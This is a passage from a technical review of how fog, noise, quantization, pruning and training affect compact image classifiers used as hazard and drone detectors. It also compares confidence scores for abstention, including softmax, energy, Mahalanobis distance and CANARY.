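where $e$ is the evidence in the picture, positive if it points to a hazard. With 5% hazards in training, the first term is −2.94. Suppose a fire in clear air gives $e = 6$. The difference is then 3.06, and $p$ is 0.96. If fog cuts the evidence to 22% of that, $e$ falls to 1.32 and $p$ to 0.16. The picture still contains evidence of a fire, but at a threshold of 0.5 the device raises no alarm. With no evidence at all, $p$ is 0.05.

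The output doesn't reveal this miss, because "no hazard" is also the normal answer when no hazard is present. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly argues that when a network estimates quantities, drift to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than outputs far outside the expected range, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.

Designers can move the default by giving hazard images more weight in training. If each hazard image counts $w$ times, the OCS becomes

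$$p = \frac{0.05w}{0.05w + 0.95}$$

The table applies this to the same fire in fog, to an image with no evidence, and to a harmless scene in fog with $e = -1.32$.

| Weight of hazard images | Fire in fog | No evidence | Harmless scene in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 19 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 57 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

At $w = 19$, hazards and harmless scenes count equally in training, and the default lies exactly on the threshold, so small quirks of the network decide the answer. *Panda* (2025) describes a bias of this kind on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs with equal numbers in each class. Some classes were predicted far more often than they occurred. At $w = 57$ the default is 0.75, so the device raises an alarm when the image provides no evidence.

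The drawback is a large number of false alarms. In fog too thick to show anything, the version with $w = 57$ raises an alarm on every picture. If 5% of those pictures have a hazard behind the fog, it raises 19 false alarms for each hazard it detects. If one picture in 1,000 does, it raises 999 false alarms per hazard. A camera that takes one picture a minute would raise 480 alarms during eight hours of fog. These alarms don't indicate whether there is a fire, but they do prompt someone to notice that the camera is temporarily useless.

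False alarms become more common in clear weather too. For the ideal classifier, training with weight $w$ and keeping the threshold at 0.5 gives the same alarms as training without weights and lowering the threshold to $1/(1+w)$. For $w = 57$, the lowered threshold is 0.017.

The default depends on how common hazards are in the training set, which may differ greatly from how common they are at the site. An unweighted classifier trained on PyroNear's image dataset, where 89% of the pictures show smoke, would have a default smoke probability of 0.89 and tend to raise an alarm when the image carries little information.

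### Making the default an abstention

Kang and colleagues used the drift toward constant predictions to make a network abstain. Their network predicts the reward for each possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward. A correct class earns +1, a wrong class −4 and abstention 0. CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes, so always naming the same class earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, while always abstaining earns 0. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards approached these values, and the system abstained more often.

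On four image datasets, this system earned about as much reward as an ordinary classifier on familiar images, and its advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The ordinary classifier almost never abstained, since "abstain" is never the correct label of a training image.

The same rewards do not prevent misses when hazards are rare. If 5% of images show a hazard, always answering "no hazard" earns an average reward of $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 4 = 0.75$, compared with 0 for abstaining. A network that drifts to its default would therefore report "no hazard" in thick fog. If the penalty for a miss is $c$ instead of 4, the constant answer earns $0.95 - 0.05c$, so abstention becomes the default only when $c$ is greater than 19.

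Raising the penalty $c$ for missing a hazard also changes decisions on clear pictures. If the probability of a hazard is $p$, "no hazard" has a higher expected score than abstention only when $p$ is below $1/(1+c)$. Raising $c$ from 4 to 30 lowers this limit from 20% to 3.2%. An alarm has a higher expected score than abstention only when $p$ is above 80%, because the penalty for a false alarm is still 4. The system would abstain whenever $p$ is between 3.2% and 80%. If it treats abstentions as alarms, many of those alarms will be false.

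A designer can also set the default directly. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, leave the trained network unchanged and mix its output $p_f$ with a fallback answer $p_0$:

$$p = T\,p_f + (1-T)\,p_0$$

The trust $T$ falls toward zero as the image's features move away from those of the training images. For classifiers, Ziomek and colleagues mix the network's scores with the fallback before the softmax. They fit the trust on ordinary held-out images and need no foggy or damaged ones. Their usual fallback comes from the network's average output on the training set. If 5% of the training images show hazards, that fallback would again favour "no hazard", so the designer of an alarm would have to choose a different one.

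Shrinking features could also undermine this method, which by default uses the Mahalanobis distance to judge how unusual an image is. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a detector based on this distance accepted all unfamiliar images as familiar after researchers artificially halved the size of the images' features.

### Confident errors

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions in which unfamiliar images produced stronger features instead of weaker ones. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the OCS. The other exception involved a network that estimates ages from photographs in the UTKFace dataset. Its predictions drifted toward the average when the faces were blurred, but rose when impulse noise was added. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

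Ziomek and colleagues found a larger failure on the same face photographs. Corrupting the images raised a ResNet-18's median loss from 0.39 to 8.36, on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A fallback that gave the same output for every image had a much lower loss. If the network's outputs had moved all the way to a default close to that fallback, its loss would have been about the same, so many of its outputs must have been wrong and too certain. On corrupted ImageNet images, by contrast, the network's loss approached the fallback's but never exceeded it.

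*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites the view that ReLU units are a core cause of overconfidence far from the training data. A ReLU network is made up of straight-line pieces, and the last piece continues without limit, so the scores can keep growing. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), the outputs of standard networks "explode" on toy problems, whereas a single normalisation layer keeps them within bounds. Unlimited growth does not describe the effect of fog well, because pixel values have fixed limits and fog moves them toward a uniform grey. Noise, glare and water drops are more likely to activate a network's filters strongly, since they add sharp local contrasts.

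An average drift toward the OCS, such as Kang and colleagues found for rotated sixes, can also hide confident errors on individual inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example of a rotated eight that a standard convolutional network labelled "6" with 99.95% confidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) warn that such errors pass unnoticed in systems that automatically accept confident predictions. The Indian traffic-sign system made this kind of error with the decorative roadside board.

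A network can become more overconfident even as its confidence falls, if its accuracy falls faster. Ziomek and colleagues tested a large network on CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Severe image corruption widened the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 6 to 29 percentage points. For another large network, trained on ImageNet, the gap narrowed from 6 points to 3.

### Smoke, noise and fog

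Two networks can fail in opposite directions on the same images. *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models* (Ide and Yang, 2024) tested two object detectors, YOLOv8n (3.2 million parameters) and RT-DETR-l (33 million), on 1,661 pictures of smoke from fixed cameras. At one level of added random noise, mean average precision fell by 51% for YOLOv8n and by 87% for RT-DETR-l. In example pictures at that level, YOLOv8n marked only clearly white smoke and sometimes nothing at all, while RT-DETR-l marked plain sky as smoke, once with a confidence of 0.59. Ide and Yang did not count how often each error occurred, and the test cannot measure a false alarm rate because every picture contains smoke.

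The detector YOLOv8n scores thousands of positions in each picture, and nearly all of them are background, even though about 90% of the training pictures contain smoke. Its best constant answer at any one position is therefore "no smoke". This may explain the misses, but Ide and Yang did not measure whether the features shrank.

Fog hides real plumes, but it can also push a smoke detector toward an alarm, because a pale bank of fog with soft edges looks like smoke. Sandireddy's false alarm on a foggy forest is an example.

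Ide and Yang ran a similar test, pasting a small picture of a cloud into 625 positions in each image. For YOLOv8n, the cloud turned a detection into a miss in only about nine of 935,000 trials. It turned misses into detections far more often, at reported rates of 0.495 for YOLOv8n and 0.337 for RT-DETR-l. The YOLOv8n rate cannot be right as defined, because the formula averages over all 1,661 pictures and YOLOv8n had missed only 165 of them, so its rate could not exceed 0.10. YOLOv8n also drew a box that matched the cloud in only 32 of about a million trials, so it is unclear what caused the new detections, and the experiment is weak evidence that clouds set off false alarms.

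Testers therefore have to measure, for each hazard and each condition, whether the network tends to miss the hazard or raise false alarms. Running the finished network on plain grey and black frames takes seconds and gives a first indication of its default answer. Real fog may have a different effect, so the main test needs foggy pictures both with and without the hazard, and the tester should record the scores as well as the alarms. The main danger is misses if the scores of both groups fall as the fog thickens, and false alarms if both rise. A result for one condition may not hold for another, since the same smoke camera could raise false alarms in fog and miss plumes at dusk.

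## How compression and training change the loss of accuracy

When a compact classifier misses hazards in fog, the cause may be its small size, the compression used to fit it onto the chip, or a lack of foggy pictures in training. Depending on the cause, a designer can choose a larger network, store its numbers with more bits, or train it on different pictures. The first two remedies need memory that the device may not have.

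### Small and large networks

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks on clean pictures, on simulated corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and on newly collected photographs. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of these networks. The second column is the average over all the corruptions.

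| Network | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 69.4 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 35.0 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 31.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 34.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 74.1 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 |

MobileNetV2, a common choice for phones, is about 4 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean pictures and 7.6 points less accurate on corrupted ones. The gap on clean pictures accounts for much of the gap on corrupted ones. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with about 1.5 points of corrupted accuracy, a rate that predicts a gap of 6.4 points on corrupted pictures. In the DenseNet family, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with 2.1 points of corrupted accuracy, which would predict a gap larger than 7.6 points.

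Taori and colleagues call the part that clean accuracy does not predict "effective robustness":

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy on shifted pictures predicted from the network's clean accuracy, using a line fitted to conventionally trained networks. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs in the same classes, MobileNetV2 came within 0.2 points of the line and ResNet-50 fell 0.8 points below it. MobileNetV2 therefore lost no more accuracy than expected, though that test includes no fog or darkness.

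The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to performance on corrupted images. VGG-16 has roughly 40 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2 but does worse on such images. NASNet-Mobile, also designed for phones, does better on them than ResNet-50 despite its lower accuracy on clean images.

A newer comparison, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), also found that corruption error tends to fall as networks grow to about 100 million parameters, and hardly at all beyond that. A well-designed small network can still do better than a larger one. EdgeNeXt-S, which combines convolution with a transformer's attention mechanism, has 5.6 million parameters, and ResNet-50 has 25.6 million. Both get 80% of clean pictures right, but on ImageNet-C EdgeNeXt-S scores 51.8% and ResNet-50 scores 46.4%. EdgeNeXt-S also leads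 by 2 points on ImageNet-3DCC, a set of corruptions that take account of the distances in the scene.

Training matters as well. The ResNet-50 in this comparison has a mean corruption error of 68.0%, compared with 76.7% for the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. The architecture is the same, so better training probably explains the lower error.

These results apply to phone-class devices more than to microcontrollers. Even at one byte per weight, EdgeNeXt-S would need more than 5 MB of flash, and a typical microcontroller has 1 MB.

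### Rounding weights to four bits

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, measured how much quantization adds to the loss of accuracy. They rounded the weights of trained networks to 4 bits without further training. Their main example is DeiT-small, a vision transformer, which compares patches of a picture with one another instead of sliding filters across it. Quantization shrank its file from 84 MB to 26 MB.

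On clean ImageNet images, DeiT-small lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. Under the most severe contrast change in ImageNet-C, it lost 5.6 points, falling from 39.5% to 33.8%, and under three kinds of severe noise it lost 3.9 to 4.3 points. The researchers chose these four corruptions as the worst cases, so the usual loss is smaller. They also report that the gap between the two versions widens as the corruption gets worse.

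With fewer bits, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted images even less well. The table gives DeiT-small's accuracy in per cent, with results for the four severe corruptions averaged. The last column shows accuracy with the small repair module described below.

| Bits per weight | Clean | Severe corruptions | Severe corruptions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9 | 34.0 | – |
| 4 | 78.9 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
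| 3 | 73.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A tester who used only clean pictures would see the 3-bit network lose 6 points of accuracy and might accept that loss to save memory. Under severe corruption, however, the network loses almost two thirds of its correct answers.

The repair module is called an adapter. It leaves the quantized network as it is and adds a correction to the scores:

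$$z = z_q + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A u$$

In this formula, $u$ contains the $d$ features that enter the last layer, and $z_q$ contains the scores that the quantized network produces for its $C$ classes. The matrix $A$ reduces the features to $r$ numbers, $B$ turns those into $C$ corrections, and $\alpha$ scales them. Only $A$ and $B$ need training, and together they contain $r(d + C)$ numbers. For DeiT-small, with 384 features, 1,000 classes and $r = 64$, that is 88,576 numbers, or about a third of a megabyte.

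Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained the adapter on 5% of ImageNet's training images, all of them clean. The adapter recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 accuracy points lost under contrast change, but at most a tenth of the loss under each kind of noise.

In their 4-bit tests, ResNet-50 lost only 0.07 points of accuracy on clean pictures and 0.15 under severe impulse noise, but the software probably left all the convolutional layers at full precision. The network's file shrank only from 97.8 MB to 91.0 MB, whereas storing the whole network in 4 bits would have reduced it to about 12 MB. The 6.8 MB saving is what one would expect from quantizing the final layer alone. These results therefore provide little evidence about how quantization affects convolutional networks.

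Under impulse noise, the adapter improved ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.4 points, about 50 times the loss from quantization. Most of that gain must therefore come from the extra training of the last layer, and some of the gain on DeiT-small may too. Fitting the adapter to the full-precision networks as well would separate the effect of the extra training from that of correcting quantization errors.

Most classifiers on microcontrollers are convolutional and use 8 bits for both the weights and the intermediate values. *Recti-Q* tests a different design, with fewer bits for the weights and no rounding of the intermediate values, so its figures do not apply to them. Engineers should still follow its lesson for testing and run the fog and noise tests on the quantized network that will go onto the device, since good results from the full-precision version may not hold for the quantized one.

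### Confidence and quantization

Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021), in *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, explain why quantization often reduces accuracy so little on clean images. Rounding acts like noise on the scores, and it changes an answer only if it puts another class in the lead. Low-confidence answers change most easily because their lead is small. But they are also the most likely to be wrong already, and changing a wrong answer cannot reduce accuracy.

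Overconfidence can reduce the accuracy a network loses to quantization. Suppose quantization changes 100 answers that a network gave with 50% confidence. If its confidence is accurate, about 50 of those answers were right and become errors. If the network is overconfident and 30 were right, it loses only 30 correct answers. An overconfident network also gives more of its correct answers with a score so far above the next class that rounding can't change the answer.

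Xia and colleagues kept the intermediate values at 8 bits and lowered the weights from 8 bits to 4. At first, mostly low-confidence answers changed, and the number of errors rose by only a small fraction of the number of changed answers. As the rounding became coarser, confident answers began to change too, and errors rose faster. This happened sooner in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet than in a more overconfident ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100. The comparison is weak evidence at best about the role of overconfidence, because the two networks also differ in their data and in how much noise rounding adds.

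MobileNetV2 was more fragile than ResNet-50, although its confidence was about as accurate as ResNet-50's. The researchers suspect that the same rounding causes more noise in MobileNetV2's scores. They used only clean pictures, so the experiment does not show how much 8-bit storage reduces a MobileNet's accuracy in fog.

Their argument suggests why compression might reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of a rare hazard, a fire in clear air gives "hazard" a lead of 3.06 over "no hazard". Fog that leaves 55% of the evidence cuts the lead to 0.36. If rounding lowers each lead by 0.5, the device still raises an alarm in clear air but misses the fire in fog.

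Quantization can cause new misses that don't show up in overall accuracy if the number of false alarms falls at the same time. Comparing the original and quantized models image by image would reveal these misses.

Training a network to give more accurate confidence may make it less tolerant of quantization. Correcting the confidence after training does not have this drawback.

### Pruning

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, pruned VGG and ResNet networks that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They compared three methods. Weight pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, filter pruning removes the filters with the smallest total weight, and channel pruning removes channels that the network has learned to scale down almost to zero. They raised the pruning ratio in steps from 0 to 70% and trained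 each pruned network for another 40 rounds.

Weight pruning reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, at every pruning ratio. With filter and channel pruning, the error stayed at or below its original level up to ratios of 40 or 50% and rose only slightly after that. On corrupted images, the pruned networks were about as accurate as the originals or better, except that ResNet-164 began to lose accuracy once channel pruning reached about 60%.

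The networks were not robust, with or without pruning. Accuracy fell from more than 90% on clean images to less than 55% under the most severe corruptions, and the calibration error grew to several times its value on clean images.

The pruning ratios also overstate how much some networks shrank. In ResNet-110, Mitra and colleagues removed filters only from the first layer of each block in the first of three stages, so a ratio of 50% left most of the network unpruned. Weight pruning leaves zeros scattered through the network, which save time or memory only with special software or hardware. The pruned networks had extra training that the originals apparently did not, which may explain some of the improvement.

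However, Mitra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hooker and colleagues in which heavy weight pruning clearly reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures. Large networks such as VGG-19 probably have spare capacity on a task with ten classes and pictures 32 pixels wide. A MobileNet has much less spare capacity, so a designer cannot assume that pruning it by half would be as harmless.

### Training a drone detector on fog

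The most detailed figures on how much accuracy training can recover come from airport security. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added simulated fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground. They used YOLOv5m, an object detector with about 21 million parameters, which is too large for a microcontroller. They trained one version only on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, then averaged the results of three training runs for each version.

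They made ten levels of fog with the scattering formula introduced earlier, raising its coefficient $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.14. The videos come without distances, so the researchers substituted a value that depends only on the position in the picture:

$$d = \sqrt{\max(\text{height}, \text{width})} - 0.04\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of pixels from the centre. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, $d$ is 43.8 at the centre and about zero in the corners. The fog is therefore thickest at the centre, where the camera operators kept most of the drones, and the corners stay clear. Even the lightest level leaves 11% of the contrast at the centre ($e^{-0.05 \times 43.8}$), and the heaviest leaves 0.2%. The levels cannot be converted into visibility in metres because $d$ is not a real distance.

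The next table shows the share of drones that each version missed and its precision, both in per cent.

| Fog ($\beta$) | Missed, clear training | Missed, fog training | Precision, clear training | Precision, fog training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 10.4 | 97.1 | 94.6 |
| 0.05 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 86.6 | 94.2 |
| 0.07 | 61.8 | 18.4 | 72.7 | 92.6 |
| 0.09 | 81.3 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 90.0 |
| 0.11 | 95.8 | 34.7 | 18.1 | 80.5 |
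| 0.14 | 99.0 | 74.9 | 8.5 | 51.7 |

At $\beta = 0.07$, fog training cut the share of missed drones from 62% to 18%. In the heaviest fog, the fog-trained model still missed three quarters of them, but many of the drones may have differed from the sky by less than one grey level.

The detector trained on clear pictures mostly failed by losing confidence. From about $\beta = 0.09$, it made almost no confident correct detections, while the version trained on fog still made many with a confidence near 0.8. The remaining boxes were placed about as accurately as in clear air. This fits the drift toward a default answer, which for a detector is to report no object.

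A camera with a fixed threshold might do worse than the table suggests. The standard evaluation program for YOLOv5 picks the threshold that gives the best F1 score on each test set, so if the researchers used it, the threshold changed with the fog. That would fit a sudden change in their results between $\beta = 0.07$ and 0.08, where the precision of the version trained on clear pictures fell from 73% to 34% while the share of drones it found hardly changed.

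### The cost in clear weather

Fog training lowered mean average precision on clear pictures from 0.567 to 0.515, about 9%. Precision fell by 2.5 points and the share of missed drones rose by 2.3 points, so the figures show both more false detections and more misses, although Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute the drop to false detections alone. The drop in mean average precision was largest for small drones, at 15%, compared with 8% for large ones, which is a disadvantage for a system meant to spot drones while they are still far away.

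Whether fog training is worthwhile depends on the local weather. Suppose a site has only clear air and fog at $\beta = 0.07$. Fog training adds 2.3 misses per 100 drones in clear air and prevents 43.4 in fog, so it reduces total misses only if fog is present more than 5% of the time. An operator who expects intruders to take advantage of fog would prefer the fog-trained version even at a clearer site.

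The benefit in real fog is likely to be smaller, because the researchers trained and tested the detector with the same formula and the same ten fog levels. Simulated fog also has too little noise, because the formula weakens noise along with contrast. At the centre of the frame, with $\beta = 0.09$, a drone 100 grey levels darker than the sky ends up only 2 levels darker, and the noise of a real camera could hide that difference. The detector may have learned to amplify faint contrasts that a real picture would not contain.

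### Augmentation with other corruptions

Training on altered copies of pictures is called augmentation. It takes no memory on the device, because the extra work happens during training, but it can prepare a network too narrowly. Taori and colleagues include a ResNet-50 trained with simulated fog. Its accuracy was 71.8% on clean images, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and averaged 37.9% over all corruptions, compared with 42.1%. It may well have improved on fog itself.

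Training on a wider variety of altered pictures works better. A ResNet-50 trained on noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression averaged 51.8% accuracy on corrupted pictures, though its clean accuracy fell to 72.7%. Another ResNet-50, trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each picture, averaged 50.8% on corrupted pictures and 77.5% on clean ones. Both are full-sized networks, and a compact one may lose more clean accuracy when trained on the same variety.

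Gains on simulated corruptions often do not carry over to real changes. In one of Taori and colleagues' examples, training with altered colour saturation cut the accuracy loss on such pictures from 12 points to 1, but the network still lost 18 points on video frames that differ only slightly from one another, against 19 for an ordinary network. Across all their tests, only training on larger and more varied collections of real photographs helped with several kinds of natural shift, and not always. For a camera on a foggy hillside, labelled pictures of real fog are therefore more valuable than another simulation.

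### Adapting on the device

A device can also adjust its network to the conditions it meets. The simplest method uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each channel:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

The mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ come from the training pictures, while $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned constants. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 in training, and fog reduces them to 0.5 and 0.25. A value of 0.75 is high for a foggy picture, but normalizing it with the training mean and spread gives $(0.75 - 2)/1 = -1.25$, which is low. Using the mean and spread measured in fog gives $(0.75 - 0.5)/0.25 = +1$.

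Wang and colleagues list a mean corruption error of 64.9% for a ResNet-50 adapted in this way, though they took their figures from papers that used different test procedures. They point out that the method needs a batch of pictures, since one picture gives a poor estimate of the mean and spread. Thirty-two colour pictures of 96 by 96 pixels need 885 KB, about seven times the RAM of a typical microcontroller. A running average stores only two numbers per channel instead of the pictures, but it reacts more slowly.

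Quantized models are also harder to adapt, because engineers usually merge batch normalisation into the weights of the preceding layer before they quantize, as Xia and colleagues did. The device then has no separate mean and spread to update unless the designer keeps batch normalisation as a separate step, which takes more memory and time.

Retraining the weights on the device takes far more memory than running the network, because the chip must store the intermediate outputs of every layer it adjusts until it has calculated the changes. Retraining also needs a training signal, but nobody labels the pictures taken in the field. If the network learns from its own answers instead, it can reinforce its mistakes.

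Adaptation is especially risky for a fixed camera because its recent pictures all show the same scene, usually without a hazard. If smoke drifts across the view for an hour, the updated mean and spread include the smoke, and the network may begin to treat it as normal. A dirty lens can shift the mean and spread in the same way. Adaptation also changes the network after engineers have tested it, so the miss rate they measured at the chosen threshold may no longer apply.

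*Recti-Q* suggests a safer approach, in which engineers train a small corrective adapter elsewhere and send it to the devices. In a test on sketches of objects from seven classes, a 6 KB adapter recovered 0.8 of the 4 points of accuracy that DeiT-small had lost to quantization. Engineers can test the adapter on foggy pictures, and choose a new threshold if necessary, before they send it to any camera.

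## Confidence scores and the option to abstain

In selective classification, the device computes a confidence score $s(x)$ for each image $x$, answers only if the score reaches a threshold $t$, and otherwise abstains. This threshold is separate from the alarm threshold, which chooses between "smoke" and "no smoke". If fog causes wrong answers but also lowers their scores below $t$, the device abstains instead of giving those answers.

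### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of images that get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For $N$ images,

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{|\{x : s(x) \geq t\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{|\{x : s(x) \geq t,\ \text{answer wrong}\}|}{|\{x : s(x) \geq t\}|}$$

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten images right and gives its two wrong answers the lowest scores. It can then reach zero risk at 80% coverage by abstaining on those two images. If one of the wrong answers gets the highest score instead, no threshold can exclude it unless the classifier abstains on all ten images.

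| Images answered | Risk, both errors at the bottom (%) | Risk, one error at the top (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

In the first case, abstaining on two images removes every error. In the second, the confident error remains until the device abstains on every image. Once only nine answers are left, raising the threshold further increases the risk because it removes only correct answers. The average risk over all ten coverage levels, known as the area under the curve, is 0.03 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Researchers often subtract the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would give. The remainder, called e-AURC, is 0 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

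*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those that meet a target accuracy. At a 95% target, the chosen threshold gives eight answers in the first case, and no threshold qualifies in the second. The paper chooses thresholds using the test images themselves, which is acceptable for comparing methods but makes each one look better than it would in service. The next section covers thresholds that come with a guarantee.

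Like accuracy, selective risk can be low even when a classifier misses many hazards, if hazards are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a hazard, and the device answers 900 images, including 20 of those 50. If it misses the hazard in 10 of those 20 and makes no other errors, its selective risk is only 1.1%, even though it misses half of the hazards in the images it answers. A useful report therefore gives the miss rate for hazards among the answered images and the number of hazards among the abstentions.

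### Softmax, energy and distance

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

Abstaining when confidence falls below a threshold needs no extra memory, but it can fail badly in a hazard alarm. In the earlier example, where hazards made up 5% of the training data, the hazard probability was 0.16 for a fire in fog and 0.05 for an image with no evidence. The confidence in "no hazard" was therefore 0.84 and 0.95, respectively. With a threshold of 0.9, the device would abstain in moderate fog but confidently answer "no hazard" in fog too thick to see through.

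The energy score uses the class scores $z_c$ before the softmax:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \ln \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Unlike the softmax probabilities, the energy score reflects the overall size of the class scores. Class scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 3.0 give an energy score of 3.2. If all three drop by 2, the probabilities stay the same but the energy score falls to 1.2.

A distance score compares the features that enter the last layer, $\phi(x)$, with those of the training images. One version uses the $k$-th nearest training image, whose features are $\phi^{(k)}$:

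$$s_{\text{dist}}(x) = -\lVert \phi(x) - \phi^{(k)} \rVert$$

The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far the features lie from the average of each class, taking account of how they normally vary.

Shin and Kim compared these scores on ImageNet networks. The table shows the percentage of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer has the higher score. Random scores would give 50%. The figures are averages over 77 shifted test sets: the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, a set of hard-to-classify photographs, and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

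| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |

The softmax score did best on all three networks. Researchers developed the other scores mainly to detect unfamiliar images, but a network can be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one. A distance score may lead a device to abstain on foggy images it would have classified correctly. Distance scores are more useful for a semantic shift, when the object belongs to none of the classes and every answer is wrong.

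### Calibration and ranking

A score of 0.9 is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers with that score are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts answers into $M$ intervals of confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in interval $m$. A low ECE does not mean that a threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and always gives a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can pick out its errors. A second classifier, also right on 80%, gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98. With intervals a tenth wide, its ECE is 0.19, yet a threshold of 0.985 removes every error.

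Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence after training, divides all class scores by one constant. With two classes, this doesn't change the ranking of images by confidence, so the calibration error can fall while the risk-coverage curve stays the same.

*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) gives further reasons not to rely on ECE. Networks give most answers a high confidence, so a few intervals of the confidence range dominate the result, which also depends on where the intervals begin and end. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and overconfidence is the dangerous error in a device that abstains.

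### CANARY: adding a distance to softmax confidence

Shin and Kim's own score, CANARY, combines the softmax probability with information that the probability leaves out. ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 features, but the maximum softmax probability is a single number. For any given image, small changes to the features in 767 independent directions have almost no effect on that number.

The method needs no retraining. It starts by finding the directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes the main 512:

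$$r(x) = (I - VV^{\top})(\phi(x) - \mu)$$

The columns of $V$ are the removed directions and $\mu$ is the average of the features. Shin and Kim reason that the main directions mostly separate the classes, which softmax confidence already reflects. Removing these directions leaves 256 numbers per image for ViT-B/16.

The next step measures the distance from $r(x)$ to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. If the network answers "smoke", only correctly classified smoke images count. CANARY then converts the distance to a percentile $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther from their neighbours. It converts the softmax confidence to a percentile $s_m$ in the same way, and combines the two:

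$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ comes from ordinary validation images, so the method needs no foggy or damaged ones. With $w = 0.8$, an image with $s_m = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.01$ has a combined score of −1.33. Its confidence is unremarkable, but 99% of correctly classified images lie closer to their neighbours. A second image with lower confidence but a typical distance, $s_m = 0.3$ and $s_r = 0.5$, scores −1.10, so the device would abstain on the first image before the second.

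Shin and Kim tested five networks on the 77 shifted test sets, 385 settings in all. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of them, measured by e-AURC, but the gains were small. On average, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 0.1 percentage points for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, and by 0.9 points for EfficientNet-B4. Average gains on simulated weather ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points. The largest gain in the main test was 2.8 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on drawings and other renditions. The best weight $w$ was 0.95 for two of the five networks, so their combined score is almost the same as the softmax score. This helps explain why the gains were small and losses were rare.

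The other two models, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, were both large, and none of the five was a compact classifier for a microcontroller. In a further test on CIFAR-100, the distance alone put 55% to 57% of pairs in the right order, little better than guessing, which is a reason for caution about small networks trained on small images.

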